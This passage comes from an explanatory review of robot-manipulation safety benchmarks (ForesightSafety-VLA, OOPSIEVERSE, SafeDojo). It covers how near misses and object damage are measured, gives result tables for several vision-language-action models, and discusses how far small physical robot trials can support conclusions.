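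In simulation, the corresponding shares were much closer, at 83% for both constrained methods and 74% for WMPO and WoVR. The paper doesn't explain why the difference was so much larger on the robot. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but an independent team would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on the size of the difference. In simulation, SafeDojo and WMPO also had a separately trained model for each task, while WoVR used one model for four tasks. The SafeDojo team built its own version of SafeVLA for these tests, using the same base model as the other methods, so its scores may not match those of the original.

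### Measuring safety in manipulation

A robot arm can finish its task but hit someone on the way, so *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts attempts into four groups by whether they succeeded and whether they broke a hard safety limit. The benchmark has 66 simulated tabletop scenarios with physical hazards such as excessive force, hot objects, forbidden areas and two arms too close together. It can also add misleading instructions or degraded images to these scenarios, and covers 13 categories of danger in all.

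The benchmark also measures near misses. Each hazard has a warning zone around its hard limit. If the gripper must stay 5 centimetres from a hot pan and the warning zone is 3 centimetres wide, a gripper 6 centimetres away adds to the cost without breaking the limit. At 4 centimetres, it violates the limit. A separate measure counts the steps spent in warning zones or past the hard limits. In one successful attempt to lift a pot, the arm spent 62% of its time in these areas.

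| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 |

OpenVLA-oft, the best of the four models, broke a hard limit in 21% of its attempts, and ACT did so in 49%. Excessive caution did not explain the weaker models' failures. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on a model's visual perception and arm control, and that a filter added afterwards is unlikely to be enough. The ranking supports the first claim, but they didn't test a filter or a model trained under constraints.

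They also varied the scene, the instruction and the image separately. Rewording an instruction did little harm unless it became ambiguous or malicious. Tighter spaces and extra hazards did the most damage. With poorer lighting, blocked views and other image changes, the safety cost began to rise before success collapsed, so measuring success alone would have detected the danger late. Hot objects were the hardest hazard for both OpenVLA-oft and ACT, probably because avoiding them requires judging distance accurately.

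Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, measure damage instead of distance. Each object and the robot itself start with a health of 100, which falls after hard contact, extreme temperatures or exposure to liquid. For contact, the loss at each step is

$$d=\Lambda\,\max(F-F_0,\ 0)$$

where *F* is a weighted sum of the forces on the object, *F*<sub>0</sub> is the load it can bear and *Λ* sets its fragility. If a glass can bear a load of 20 and has a fragility of 0.5, a load of 30 costs it 5 points. A load of 15 costs nothing, so gentle contact counts as safe, unlike in SafeLIBERO.

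Without further training on the test tasks, GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, finished an average of 60% of attempts across eight tasks, but only 11% without damage. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without damage in only 4%. It moved an object from a counter to the microwave in only 20% of attempts, though every success was free of damage. Average health in that task was 29, so its failures must have been destructive.

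The size of these results depends on each object's load limit and fragility, which users of the benchmark set by hand. If a microwave door's limit were too low, an ordinary pull would look destructive. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the computed damage only approximates real damage. The paper reports 30 attempts per task, but every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests there were 25.

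The high damage rates are consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding that stronger models are safer. They compared models with each other, while GR00T's scores show how much damage a single capable model can still do. Scores also don't carry over from one benchmark to another. About one in eight of OpenVLA-oft's successes was unsafe in ForesightSafety-VLA. For the SafeDojo team's version of the same model, the share was one in four in simulation and one in two on the physical arms.

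Damage scores can also improve training. Balaji and colleagues subtracted damage from the reward as a fixed penalty, without a cost budget. Further training with this penalty raised safe completion from 20% to 100% for a policy that moves a cup of water, but only from 13% to 33% for one that puts a cereal box on a shelf. They also discarded demonstrations in which any object's health fell below 95, trained policies on the rest, and tested them on a physical arm. In 20 attempts, the arm behaved unsafely three times, compared with 15 times for a policy trained on demonstrations that people recorded without seeing the damage scores.

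### How far the robot trials go

The physical tests are much smaller than the simulated ones, and each counts something different. The table includes the test in which Nakamura and colleagues' safety filter protected an open bag of sweets:

| Test | Policy input | Physical trials | Violations counted | Person or separate controller able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Depth images | 60 in total | None; only success | None reported |
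| *SafeDojo* | Colour images | 50 per method | Touching the box | None reported for SafeDojo itself; AEGIS filters actions |
| Balaji and colleagues | Object positions | 20 per method | Toppled objects, spills on a laptop, unsafe contact | None reported |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Camera images | 15 per policy, with and without the filter | Spilled sweets | Yes, the filter replaces actions |

Balaji and colleagues' result is good evidence that behaviour learned from simulated damage transfers to a real arm. The policy received the objects' positions instead of images, so the result isn't evidence about vision. The SoloParkour policy did work from a real depth camera, which has errors that exact simulated depth doesn't. But the results on the physical robot don't show how often it exceeded the torque or contact limits it had been trained to respect.

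In ForesightSafety-VLA, each model made 50 attempts at each of the 66 scenarios, or 3,300 in total, and the simulator checked every step. Even 50 physical attempts without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of about 6%, and 20 attempts with a rate of about 14%. Simulation can measure much rarer accidents, but only the kinds that its designers modelled. Solo-12's battery problem, which would never have appeared in its simulator, showed up within a few dozen physical runs.

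Interventions can also lower the accident count without making the policy safer. If an operator stops an arm just before it hits a box, the trial has no collision, but the policy was still about to cause one. A fair report would separately count these stops and every action that a filter replaced. In the experiment with the sweets, the filter's contribution is clear because Nakamura and colleagues also ran the same policy without it.

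These robots all learned their policies from simulators, world models or recorded demonstrations, not by trial and error on hardware. The physical trials therefore tested only finished policies and did not measure constraint violations during training.
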